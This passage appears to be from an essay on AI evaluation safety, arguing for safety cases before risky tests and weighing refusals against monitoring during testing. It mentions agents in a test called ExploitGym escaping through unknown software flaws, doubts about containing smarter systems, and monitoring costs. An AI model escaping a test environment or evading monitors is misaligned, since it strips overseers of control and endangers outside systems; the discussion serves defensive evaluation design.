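If a test can hurt outsiders, it makes sense to require a safety case before it starts. The tester would have to explain what the agents could reach, what would stop them, who could end the run and how quickly, and who would warn the owners of other systems. Writing one for ExploitGym would probably have exposed the lack of monitoring and the unsolvable tasks, but it might well have missed the unknown software flaws that let the agents out. Lawrence Chan also doubts that anyone can securely contain something much smarter than its builders, and a safety case would not solve that problem.

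The usual objection to using safeguards during testing is that they distort the measurement. OpenAI found that running the model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make it over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure, but evaluators would learn less from such a test about what a thief could do with the weights. Monitoring can leave the model's abilities unchanged until someone stops the run, so a tester can switch off refusals and keep the monitors on. OpenAI estimates that monitoring requires extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount being monitored, which a small evaluator with a tight budget may find hard to afford.
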